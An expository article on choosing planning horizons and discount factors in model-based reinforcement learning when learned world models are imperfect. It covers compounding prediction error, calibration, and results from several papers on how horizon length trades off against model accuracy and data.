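# How far ahead an agent should plan when its predictions are imperfect

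## Planning horizons, discounting and learned models

An agent, such as a robot, a chess program or the controller of a chemical plant, plans when it chooses its actions by predicting their results. Someone has to decide how far ahead it should predict. If its predictions were perfect, the only reason to stop early would be the computation required. Real predictions are imperfect, and they usually become less accurate the further ahead they go.

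A delivery robot needs about an hour to cross a city. Its traffic forecast is good for ten minutes and close to guesswork after that. It can take the ring road, which is slow at the moment, or drive through the centre, which is clear. If it compares only the next ten minutes, it picks the centre regardless of traffic later in the trip. If it compares the whole hour, it relies on fifty minutes of near-guesswork and may pick the ring road because the forecast wrongly shows a clear stretch ahead. Does planning for the whole hour make its decisions worse? And if the forecast were good for twenty minutes, how much further ahead should the robot plan?

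### The decision problem and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from rewards, has standard terms for such problems. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here includes the robot's position, its battery charge and the traffic around it. An *action* is what the agent does next, here the street it takes. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step, which the designer chooses to reflect the goal. For example, the robot might get −1 for every minute it stands still in traffic and 0 for every minute it moves. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include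 everything from the past that still matters, such as this morning's roadworks if they affect the afternoon.

The agent tries to maximise the *return*, a sum of rewards in which later ones usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends, and that it favours early rewards, which pushes the agent to reach its goals sooner. γ can also be read as a survival probability, because the agent behaves as if the task had a 1−γ chance of ending at each step.

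The *effective horizon* is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which equals 1/(1−γ). A factor of 0.9 gives 10 steps and a factor of 0.99 gives 100. Halving the gap between γ and 1 doubles the horizon. Because the horizon is measured in steps, its duration depends on how long each step lasts. In Murphy's example, a factor of 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second gives a horizon of 2 seconds, while for a robot that decides once a minute it gives 20 minutes.

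The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, since discounting reduces the weight of future rewards gradually. At γ = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the total weight still lies beyond the tenth step. A reward the robot receives an hour from now has a weight of about 0.002 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.55 at γ = 0.99.

Changing the discount factor γ can reverse an agent's decision, as two small examples in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) show. In the first, the agent can take 10 points now or walk to a jackpot of 200 that arrives four steps later. The jackpot is worth 5.12 at γ = 0.4 and 12.5 at γ = 0.5, so the agent switches to the jackpot somewhere between those settings. In the second, the left branch gives 10 points at once, while the right branch gives nothing at first, then 50, then −50, for a discounted total of 50γ − 50γ². That total is 8 at γ = 0.2,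 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 4.5 at γ = 0.9, so the agent goes left at the lowest setting, right at the middle one and left again at the highest. In the middle range, the agent gives substantial weight to the gain but too little to the loss that follows it. A somewhat longer horizon can therefore lead to a worse choice than a very short one, even when the agent knows exactly what lies ahead.

### Evaluation horizon and planning horizon

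So far γ has both defined what counts as a good result and guided the agent's choice. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate these two roles in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The *evaluation horizon* is how far into the future results count when someone judges the agent's performance. It is part of the problem, and the designer cannot change it. The *planning horizon* is how far into the future the agent looks when it chooses an action. It is a parameter of the planning method and can differ from the evaluation horizon. A discount factor used only for planning is called a *guidance discount factor*.

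The delivery robot's customer cares about the whole hour, so the evaluation horizon is one hour. The task does not set the planning horizon, so whether the robot should also plan over the whole hour is a separate decision.

Jiang and colleagues use the *planning loss* to measure how much value an agent loses by planning with a given horizon. It is the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the policy that the planner found, with both evaluated in the real environment using the evaluation discount factor. In the example with the delayed −50, suppose the evaluation factor is 0.9. The true value of the right branch is then 4.5. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.5 estimates its value at 12.5, so it chooses that branch over the 10 on the left and has a planning loss of 5.5.

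That agent had a correct model of both branches, so shortening its horizon could only hurt it. Jiang and colleagues point out that with a correct model, the only reason to plan with a lower discount factor than the task's own is to save computation. They find that when the agent has had to learn its model from limited data, a lower factor can also improve its decisions. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same setup as two decision problems with identical states, actions and rewards. The evaluation problem uses the true transition probabilities and the true γ, while the planning problem uses learned probabilities and an equal or smaller γ.

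A planner can also look a fixed number of steps ahead. Some tree-search methods convert a discount factor γ into a fixed search depth, usually 1/(1−γ). Current systems commonly plan over horizons much shorter than the task. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a planner that predicts 25 steps ahead while pursuing goals 100 steps away.

### Models, rollouts and value estimates

To plan, an agent needs a way to predict the results of its actions. This is its *model*, or *world model*. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes the agent's internal picture of the present state and an action, and returns a probability distribution over what comes next, including the reward. Some models generate video of the predicted future, while others predict only a compact list of numbers that is enough for choosing actions. The robot's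 model could be a simple program that takes the current traffic and a choice of street and predicts the traffic and the robot's position one minute later.

One minute is too short to compare routes, so the robot chains the predictions. It applies the model to the real state at the depot to predict the state at minute one, then applies the model to that prediction to get minute two, and so on. This simulated sequence is called a *rollout*. The model's *one-step error* is its error when it predicts one step ahead from a real state. Only the first step of a rollout starts from a real state. Every later step starts from a predicted one, so small errors can grow into large ones, which is called *compounding error*. The *reliable range* is the number of steps over which the predictions stay within a stated tolerance, which is ten for the robot.

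Suppose the robot stops its rollouts there. It predicts that the first ten minutes on the ring road will include 3 minutes of standing still and end at a bridge. The first ten minutes through the centre will include none and end at the market square. On the rollouts alone, the centre scores 0 and the ring road −3, so the centre looks better. From many earlier trips, the robot has also learned a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward from each state. Its estimate is −4 for the bridge and −12 for the market square. Adding these to the rollout scores gives −7 for the ring road and −12 for the centre, so the ring road is better. (The sums leave out discounting, which is harmless for a trip that is sure to end.) The value function estimates the reward for the fifty minutes that the robot did not simulate. Because it was learned from ordinary traffic on past trips, it doesn't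 account for this afternoon's traffic.

The robot could learn the bridge's value of −4 by waiting until each trip ends and counting the minutes lost after reaching the bridge. Most systems instead use *bootstrapping*, which means training one value estimate on another. Suppose the robot stands still for a minute at the bridge and then reaches a slip road whose estimate is −5. Adding the reward of −1 gives a new figure of −6 for the bridge. The robot then moves its old estimate part of the way towards −6, perhaps from −4 to −5, before it has delivered the parcel. Learning is faster this way, but any error in the slip road's estimate passes into the bridge's. An agent with a value function therefore avoids a long rollout but still relies on long-range prediction.

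Some agents simulate before every action and compare candidate plans, as the robot does. Others simulate during training, learn a policy from the imagined experience, and then act without using the model. *HaM-World* (2026) gives the official settings for a well-known system of each kind. TD-MPC2, which plans before each action and adds a learned value at the end of the rollout, simulates 3 steps. DreamerV3, which learns its policy from imagined experience, simulates 15.

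### Accuracy and calibration

Predictions can be imperfect in *accuracy*, which is how close they are to what happens, or in *calibration*, which is how well their stated confidence matches actual frequency. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a model calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

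Two forecasts of the robot's arrival time that both miss by 8 minutes on average are equally accurate, but one may have a stated standard deviation of 10 minutes and the other 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average miss should be about 0.8 of the stated standard deviation, so the first forecast is calibrated and the second is badly overconfident. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) applies this test to a robot's world model. Another check is *coverage*: about 68 per cent of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation of the forecast.

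A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. If 30 per cent of the city's streets jam at rush hour, a model that gives every street a 30 per cent chance of jamming is calibrated, but it cannot help an agent choose between two streets. Malik and colleagues therefore also ask for *sharpness*, meaning probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as the evidence allows. The usual scores for probabilistic forecasts combine the two properties, so one cannot tell from a single good score which of them a model has.

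The robot's forecast for the fiftieth minute will be less accurate than its forecast for the fifth, whether or not its stated uncertainty reflects this. If the stated uncertainty widens to match, the robot can at least weigh the distant part of the trip using accurate probabilities, and it may gain nothing by ignoring that part. If the stated uncertainty stays narrow, the robot treats guesses as facts. An argument for short horizons that is sound for an overconfident robot may therefore fail for a calibrated one.

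Most experiments cannot tell these robots apart, because they measure accuracy. Typically the experimenter varies the amount of training data or the length of the rollouts, then records prediction error and the agent's reward. Calibration may change too, but nobody measures it, so such experiments test the question about calibration only indirectly. The same is true of newer work on video world models. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing benchmarks either score each generated video by itself or compare whole datasets coarsely. Neither method would reveal whether a simulated die lands on each face a sixth of the time. *CaliBench* generates 32 videos from the same opening frame and compares the spread of outcomes with the known odds. Studies that measure calibration along a rollout are rarer still. For example, *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from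 the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026), which applies a world model to hospital records, reports calibration error separately for each rollout length.

A claim of calibration needs to specify a time span and a test population. Wang and colleagues give the example of forecasts of pedestrian positions that are "calibrated over three seconds on held-out urban routes". They add that good calibration on average proves little about the plans an agent carries out, because a planner repeatedly selects the predictions that look best, and those may be the ones whose errors most exaggerate how good the outcome will be. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly points out that researchers usually measure uncertainty on data that resemble the training set, whereas an agent in use steers towards whatever states its model recommends.

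### The settings a designer can change

A designer who distrusts the model's long-range predictions can change the discount factor, the number of simulated steps, or the penalty on uncertain predictions. All of them appear in the score that a planner might give to a candidate plan:

score = Σ γᵏ(r̂ₖ − λuₖ) + γᴴV(ŝ_H), with k running from 0 to H−1

Here r̂ₖ is the predicted reward at step k, uₖ measures the model's uncertainty at that step, ŝ_H is the last simulated state, and V is the value function.

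- The discount factor γ sets how quickly the weight of a reward falls with delay.
- The number of simulated steps H sets where the rollout ends and the value function takes over.
- The weight λ sets how much the planner subtracts from predicted reward where the model is unsure.

The settings have different effects. Cutting the robot's rollouts from ten minutes to three need not shorten its planning horizon, since V still covers the rest of the trip. The robot just relies on past traffic sooner. A lower γ shortens the horizon at the same rate on a street the robot drives daily as on one it has never seen. The penalty makes only the unfamiliar street look worse. *Truncation*, the practice of ending a rollout before the task ends, can also respond to uncertainty if the designer replaces a fixed H with a rule that stops the rollout when uₖ grows too large.

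A common choice for u in the penalty is *ensemble disagreement*, the spread in the predictions of several separately trained models. It is meant to capture uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, not from randomness in the world, which more data would not remove. In the robot system that Singh examines, the software calculates the spread of five predictors and subtracts it from the reward at each step. Singh says such a measure should rank the predictions correctly from safest to most doubtful and get the size of the errors right. Doubling λ corrects a spread that is always half of what it should be, but no single value of λ can correct one that is about right at the first step and far too small at the hundredth.

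## How small prediction errors grow over many steps

Each step of a rollout adds a new prediction error, while the errors from earlier steps grow or shrink. When a car brakes briefly on a quiet road, it soon catches up and there is no lasting effect on traffic, but the same braking can start a jam on a road near capacity. The delivery robot's model might therefore be equally accurate one minute ahead on both roads but become unreliable much sooner on the busy one.

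### The growth formula

Suppose two copies of a system start in slightly different states and receive the same actions. Let L, the *Lipschitz constant* of the dynamics, be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between them. Let ε be the model's largest one-step error.

After one step, the rollout is off by at most ε. In the next step the dynamics stretch that error to at most Lε and the model adds up to ε of its own, which makes ε(1 + L). After k steps the error is at most

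ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply kε if L = 1.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and the agent can tolerate an error of 0.1. The table gives the reliable range, in steps, that the formula guarantees for this model and for one ten times as accurate.

| L | Range at ε = 0.001 | Range at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 69 | 240 |
| 1.1 | 25 | 48 |
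| 2 | 6 | 9 |

At L = 1, the range grows in proportion to the model's accuracy, so halving the one-step error doubles it. At L = 1.1, halving the error adds only about seven steps and a tenfold improvement adds about 24. Reaching 100 steps would require a model about 1,400 times as accurate. When L is below 1, the error stays bounded however long the rollout. At L = 0.9, it never exceeds 10ε, or 0.01 here.

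Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same bound for systems with random outcomes. They measure error as the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Their L is the smaller of the world's constant and the model's, so a designer can slow the growth by training a smoother model. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, can have a similar effect. But if two nearby states lead to outcomes that are far apart in the world and close together in the model, the model must be wrong about at least one of them, so ε rises as L falls. The bound is tight for deterministic linear systems.

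The same paper also bounds the error in the predicted return, for rewards that change smoothly with the state. That bound is proportional to

γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

and holds only while γL is below 1. At L = 1.1, γ has to be below about 0.91, an effective horizon of 11 steps. Just under that limit the bound is very sensitive to γ: it is 900ε at γ = 0.9 and about 33ε at γ = 0.8. This is a reason to consider a lower discount factor for planning when errors grow quickly, although the formula leaves out whatever the agent loses by ignoring later rewards.

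### The simulation lemma

The growth formula needs a distance between states, and many problems have no natural one. In chess, moving one pawn may barely change a position's value or may lose the game. For such problems, one can instead measure how much probability the model assigns to the wrong next states, as Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh did in their 2002 *simulation lemma*.

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the model predicts rewards exactly, but at each step it may send a share δ of the probability to the wrong next states. Then for any policy, the predicted return differs from the true return by at most

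γδ / (1 − γ)²

which grows with the square of the effective horizon. The horizon enters twice because the model can go wrong at any of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, and each time it can misjudge all the reward that remains, which is up to 1/(1−γ). Errors in predicting the reward itself matter less. They do not push the rollout off course, so their contribution grows only in proportion to the horizon.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the lemma overestimates the error, and by a lot when the horizon is long. The usual proof adds δ of misplaced probability at every step without subtracting what the model has already misplaced, so the total eventually exceeds 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability still in the right place, which is at least (1−δ)ᵗ after t steps. The next table compares the bounds for a model that misplaces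 a thousandth of the probability per step.

| γ | Largest possible return | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 |

In the last row, the lemma's error bound is ten times the largest possible return. The corrected figure is still 91 per cent of that return, even though the model is right 99.9 per cent of the time. An agent that adopts the policy with the highest predicted return can lose up to twice the error in the table, because its model may overestimate that policy's return and underestimate the best policy's.

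Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that their bound can't be tightened. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives 0. In reality the agent always stays in the rewarding state, but in the model it has a δ chance per step of moving permanently to the other. Planning with this model is the same as planning with a discount factor of γ(1−δ). At γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.001, the model error alone cuts the effective horizon from 1,000 steps to 500.

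Errors reach the bound only in unusual problems, where a single mistake loses all the reward that would have followed. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn loses a few minutes and still arrives. Some theorems limit the harm from a mistake by assuming that a small change in state causes only a small change in value, and their bounds appear to grow with the horizon instead of its square. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, doubt this assumption. A slight push to a walking robot's leg can decide whether it falls, and a robot that falls loses all later rewards. They add that even where the assumption holds, the constant that links state to value can itself grow with the horizon, so the bound again grows with the square of the horizon.

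### Fixed action lists and policies that react

The growth formula applies to two runs with the same list of actions. The agent often follows a policy instead, and its response to the current state can cancel the error.

In a system whose state x becomes 1.1x + a after action a, a gap between the simulated and real states grows by 10 per cent per step under a fixed list of actions. If a policy instead chooses a = −0.5x, the next state is 0.6x and the gap shrinks by 40 per cent per step. With a one-step prediction error of ε = 0.001, the total error then never exceeds 0.0025, however long the rollout. The model and the world are unchanged, but the policy now steers both the simulated and real states towards zero, which keeps them close together. A bad policy, such as a = 0.5x, makes the gap grow by 60 per cent per step.

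In *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024), Wissmann, Hein and colleagues tested this on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. They gathered 20,000 steps of data with a policy that pushed the cart at random. The pole fell after 22 steps on average, so the data included no long balancing runs and no examples of the pole standing upright near the ends of the track. They trained small neural networks to predict the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. To get models of different quality, they also stopped training after 1, 10 and 100 passes through the data.

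With a fixed list of actions, every model drifted from the true course. The better models took longer to drift, but none stayed close for hundreds of steps. With a policy that reacted to the simulated state, all the models stayed close except the one trained for a single pass. Even the ten-pass model deviated only slightly, although its one-step error was much higher than the fully trained model's.

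Wissmann and colleagues then used 1,000-step rollouts to estimate the return of a policy at γ = 0.99, where the largest possible return is about 100. The estimates had a root-mean-square error of 3.9, compared with 26.1 for a model-free method that learned its values from the same data by bootstrapping. Their correlation with the true returns was 0.99, compared with 0.70 for the model-free estimates. The model-free method's value network was large enough to give more accurate estimates, because a network with the same layout had an error of only 6.4 when trained on the rollout estimates. Rollouts also helped with learning a policy. Using rollout estimates in a bootstrapping algorithm raised the share of iterations that produced a policy able to balance the pole every time from 3.8 to 23.3 per cent.

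So a policy's 1,000-step rollout can be accurate even when any fixed sequence of actions would go off course within a few hundred steps, and replacing the rollout with a bootstrapped value can make things worse. But cart-pole is a favourable case because it is small and deterministic, and the policy keeps returning the system to the same place, which shrinks errors. A policy that heads for states missing from the data doesn't shrink errors this way. The model also has to be good enough for the policy's corrections to work in simulation, as the failure of the one-pass model shows.

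Fan and Ramadge give a formal counterpart for deterministic systems, a milder bound whose constant depends jointly on the policy and the model. How far an agent can usefully simulate therefore depends on whether it simulates fixed lists of actions or a policy. When it compares fixed lists, prediction errors grow at the system's rate under those lists, whereas when it practises a policy inside its model, as DreamerV3 does, they grow at the system's rate with that policy in control.

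### Error curves measured in learned models

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022), Lambert, Pister and Calandra tested whether learned models behave as the formula predicts. They built linear systems with three state variables and an adjustable stability parameter. A system settles on its own when the parameter is below 1 and diverges when it is above 1. They trained neural networks on each system and measured the error at every step of long rollouts under known action sequences.

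In clearly stable systems, the error did not compound and soon reached a steady level. As the parameter approached 1, predictions deteriorated quickly, and above 1 the errors became too large to compute or plot. Other changes mattered less. More random noise raised the error without making it grow faster, and so did more state variables when Lambert and colleagues kept the dynamics comparable. On simulated robots, the type of model affected accuracy, but the ranking of the types changed from robot to robot. With data from a real miniature quadrotor, predictions were more accurate when each step covered a longer time, which suggests that an agent could also predict further ahead by taking fewer, longer steps.

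A model can be useless for planning even if its error levels off. Lambert and colleagues report that in most of these cases, the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. They also tested a model that always predicts zero. Its error does not compound, and it scored about as well as the neural networks on the simple linear systems, but no agent could plan with it.

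A more recent comparison has the same ambiguity. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of world model trained on identical data. Each model received 10 real steps, then predicted the next 90 from the actions alone. One of them, MoSim, predicts the rate of change of positions and velocities, much as a physics equation does. Its error was low at first but then grew exponentially. The errors of the other three changed less as the rollout got longer. Li and colleagues suggest that those models' predictions gradually come to reflect the system's general behavior rather than the particular situation.

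A model whose error grows exponentially can still be the most accurate if its error starts small enough. On a uniformly rotating object, MoSim's mean squared error over the 90 steps was about 0.0000001, while the next best model's was 0.0012. On the video game Pong, where the state changes abruptly, MoSim was the worst of the four models. In a task with a spinning top, errors fell late in the rollout, probably because the top had come to rest and was easy to predict. To set a horizon from curves like these, a designer needs to know the error at the relevant step and how much error the decision can tolerate, since the shape of the curve alone doesn't show either.

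### Which error predicts good planning

Researchers usually choose between models by their one-step error, which is easy to measure. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) uses a simple shooting game to show how this can go wrong. The agent's model receives one image at a time, and a single image doesn't show which way the small bullseyes on the targets are moving. The model predicts everything else perfectly. The model with the lowest possible one-step error gets a bullseye slightly wrong and produces an image that the real game would never show. It was not trained on such images, so its next prediction is worse, and within a few steps whole targets disappear. Another model makes the same one-step errors on real images but makes reasonable predictions from unrealistic ones, and an agent can plan with it.

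Talvitie proposes measuring the model's error when its input is its own earlier output, and training the model to reduce that error. He proves that this measure bounds the error in predicted value more tightly than the one-step error does, provided the world is deterministic and actions are chosen without regard to the state. In a random world, the measure can be misleading. For example, if a coin lands heads in reality but tails in the rollout, even a perfect model will appear wrong from then on.

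Several experiments in 2026 tested one-step error on LeWorldModel, a system that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, predicts how that list changes, and plans by comparing many candidate lists of actions. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reimplemented it for TwoRoom, a task in which a dot must reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. He compared three trained models on goals that lay 25 or 100 frames ahead in recorded episodes. An error of 1 in the table means the model's predictions are no better than assuming nothing moves.

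| Model | One-step error | Success, near goals | Success, far goals | Mean final distance, far goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 40.5 |
| Original developers' release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 122.5 |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 111.1 |

For near goals, more accurate models succeeded more often. For far goals, the least accurate model did best by a wide margin. The two more accurate models ended up further from the goal, on average, than random actions did, though they reached some goals and random actions reached none. When Singh allowed 150 steps instead of 50, the least accurate model's success rate rose to 80 per cent, while the others reached only 14 and 26 per cent.

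Singh suggests that an accurate model may lead the planner to commit to extreme actions and overshoot, but he did not test this. He had only three models and trained each of his own once. The least accurate model also received one past frame as input, while the others received three, and this difference could explain the result just as well as accuracy could. The planner looked only 25 frames ahead, carried out its plan and planned again. The far goals were therefore well beyond its horizon, and the result does not show errors accumulating over 100 simulated frames.

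Cheung and He (2026) give stronger evidence for a more modest conclusion in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. They continued training the released LeWorldModel three times per task, with different random seeds, and tested planning during training. On PushT, where the agent pushes a block into position, the first extra pass through the data cut the one-step error by 32 per cent and raised success from 90 to 94 per cent. Over the next four passes, the error kept falling but success did not change. Across the fifteen models saved during these runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. On TwoRoom, error fell by 93 per cent and success fell by 0.7 percentage points, a change indistinguishable from zero.

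The already high success rate on PushT does not seem to explain why it stopped rising. For starting positions that were rare in the training data, success began at 80 per cent, rose with the first pass and then also stopped rising. The tests could not detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points, so a small benefit may have gone unnoticed. Better one-step accuracy seems to help only up to a point, though Cheung and He found no sign that it does harm.

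Part of the reason may be that a planner has to pick out the better plan, and a model's predictions can improve a great deal without making it much better at that. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) splits LeWorldModel's error into a part shared by all the candidate plans from a given start and a part that differs between them, which can change their ranking. Over ten passes of training on PushT, the total error fell by 82 per cent, but the part that differs between plans fell by only 22 per cent. On TwoRoom the figures were 68 and 30 per cent. These results come from one training run per task. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) compares 300 candidate plans of five steps each and finds that models with similar one-step error can select plans of substantially different quality.

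It also matters which facts the model gets wrong. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a grid world in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six affect the decision. Two of the models they tested had total errors over ten steps that differed by 1 per cent. The agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the model that was wrong about irrelevant details, and 37 per cent of the time with the model that was wrong about the agent, the key and the door. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the six relevant numbers. Looking further ahead made relevant errors more harmful but left irrelevant ones harmless. Errors too small to put the agent in the wrong square did no damage in a shallow search, but they could build up in a deeper one.

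Most of those 55 models were artificial, with noise that Wang and colleagues added deliberately. Among the seven that learned from data, neither measure ranked the models reliably. One of the seven had the lowest relevant error of all but succeeded 4 per cent of the time, because its rollouts drifted into states unlike its training data. In a separate test, a model was trained on random behaviour that rarely included picking up the key, and it never learned that doing so lets the agent open the door. Its average errors were small, but it predicted that every route through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal.

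## Lowering the discount factor when the model is learned from limited data

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, so it tends to pick plans that its model overrates. Suppose the delivery robot has driven every street three times. If a street jams on 30 per cent of trips, there is about a one in three chance that the robot has never met a jam there, and its model will then predict that the street is always clear. The robot can make one such mistake when it compares only the next street on each route, but it can combine a dozen of them when it plans a route across the whole city, and the route that looks best will often be one where its past trips happened to be lucky. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls this *planner overfitting*, because the plan fits chance patterns in the data.

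Jiang and colleagues use the same idea to explain why a lower guidance discount factor can improve an agent's decisions. Their planner treats the learned model as exactly right, so the explanation applies to agents that ignore their uncertainty.

### Fewer policies to choose from

A planner returns whichever policy is best in its model. When data are scarce, the model's transition probabilities could be almost anything, so Jiang and colleagues ask how many different policies the planner might return. They hold the states, actions and rewards fixed and count every policy that is optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. Their Theorem 1 shows how this set of candidates depends on γ:

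- At γ = 0 the set contains one policy, as long as every state has a single action with the highest immediate reward.
- Raising γ can add policies to the set but never removes any.
- When γ is close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. This requires that some states offer a better reward than others.

Jiang and colleagues describe the last figure as "almost all" of the |A|^|S| possible policies. With 10 states and 2 actions, it is a guaranteed minimum of 256 out of 1,024.

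At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, so the transition probabilities don't affect which policy is optimal. Jiang and colleagues show that if a policy is optimal under some transition probabilities at one γ, it is also optimal under some transition probabilities at any higher γ. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5. Now change the world so that at each step it stays in the same state with probability 8/9 and otherwise moves as before. At γ = 0.9, every policy in the changed world has exactly five times the return it had in the original world at γ = 0.5, so the same policy is still optimal.

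The proof that the set becomes large uses two states, one with the highest possible reward and another whose best reward is lower. Given a policy, it constructs a world where following the policy leads straight to the higher-reward state, any other action leads to the lower-reward state, and the agent stays for ever in whichever of the two it reaches. When γ is near 1, the long-term difference in reward outweighs any immediate reward, so the policy is optimal. The exponent is |S|−2 because the construction works for any choice of actions outside those two states.

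The theorem doesn't establish whether the set grows gradually with γ or jumps from small to large at some value. A jump would make γ a poor way to control the set's size. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* estimates the growth by drawing random transition probabilities for problems with 10 states and 2 actions. The number of optimal policies rose gradually from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99.

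### The bound on planning loss

Theorem 2 turns the policy count into a limit on the planning loss. Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, and has observed the result of each action in each state n times. Let |Π| be the number of candidate policies at the chosen γ. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the planning loss is at most

R_max(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n)

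The first term is the loss from planning less far ahead than the task requires. It would apply even to a perfect model, and it falls to zero when γ reaches γ_eval. The second term is the loss from planning with a model estimated from n samples. It decreases with n and increases with γ. The number of policies matters because the planner chooses one after the data are collected. For a single policy fixed in advance, n samples may give a good estimate of its value. But with a thousand candidates, at least one is likely to look much better than it is, and the planner will tend to choose it.

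The trade-off is easier to see in terms of horizons. Write h for the planning horizon 1/(1−γ), H for the evaluation horizon 1/(1−γ_eval), and c for the square root. If the policy count stays at its maximum, the bound becomes

R_max(H − h + 2ch²)

which is smallest at h = 1/(4c), or at H if 1/(4c) is larger than H. Since c falls with the square root of n, the best horizon grows with the square root of the data. Four times as many samples halve the typical error in the model's probabilities and double the best horizon.

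In a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, an evaluation horizon of 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible return is 100, so no policy can lose more than that.

| Samples per state-action pair | Best h | Corresponding γ | Bound at best h | Bound at h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.68 | 98 | 1,608 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.90 | 95 | 508 |
| 100,000 | 31 | 0.97 | 84 | 161 |
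| 1,000,000 | 98 | 0.99 | 51 | 51 |

These figures come from a very loose bound. With 1,000 samples per pair, even at the best horizon, the bound guarantees only that the agent won't lose more than 98 of a possible 100. The table shows which way the horizon should move as data accumulate, but a designer could not use it to set γ.

The number of policies has little effect on these figures, because it appears in the bound only inside a logarithm and a square root. With a single candidate policy instead of 1,024, the best horizon would be only about one and a half times as long. Nearly all of the bound's dependence on the horizon comes from h², which arises for the same reason as the squared horizon in the simulation lemma. The number of policies matters more in large problems. With 1,000 states, a million samples per pair would give a best horizon of 13 steps instead of 98.

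Jiang and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for an agent that has to learn the rewards. This version replaces the policy count with a measure of how closely the possible value estimates can fit random noise. The measure clearly rose with γ when they calculated it for 10,000 random problems, but they did not prove that it does so in general.

### Tests on random problems

To see whether the effect occurs in practice, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to 5 of the 10 states, with random probabilities and random rewards between 0 and 1. The evaluation discount factor was 0.99. For each problem, they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories). Each trajectory began in a random state and continued for ten random actions. They estimated a model from each dataset by counting, found the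 model's optimal policy for each of a range of discount factors, and calculated how well each policy would do in the true problem.

Planning loss was lower for intermediate values of γ than for very low values or 0.99. The best γ rose with the amount of data in almost every problem, and its average across all problems rose from about 0.4 with the smallest datasets to about 0.65 with the largest. In a related test, increasing γ kept improving the policy's return in the learned model, but its return in the true problem improved at first and then fell. Overfitting in statistics follows the same pattern, in which performance on the training data improves while performance on new data gets worse.

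Even the largest of these datasets contained only about 25 samples per state-action pair. With so few samples, the bound in the worked example is smallest at γ = 0, which gives a shorter horizon than the ones that did best in the experiments. Those were still only about two to three steps, for a task with an evaluation horizon of 100. They were probably this short partly because the test problems were random. When every action can send the agent to any of half the states, its influence on the future fades within a few steps, so planning further ahead would gain little even with a perfect model. The effects of a wrong turn last much longer in a maze or on a delivery route.

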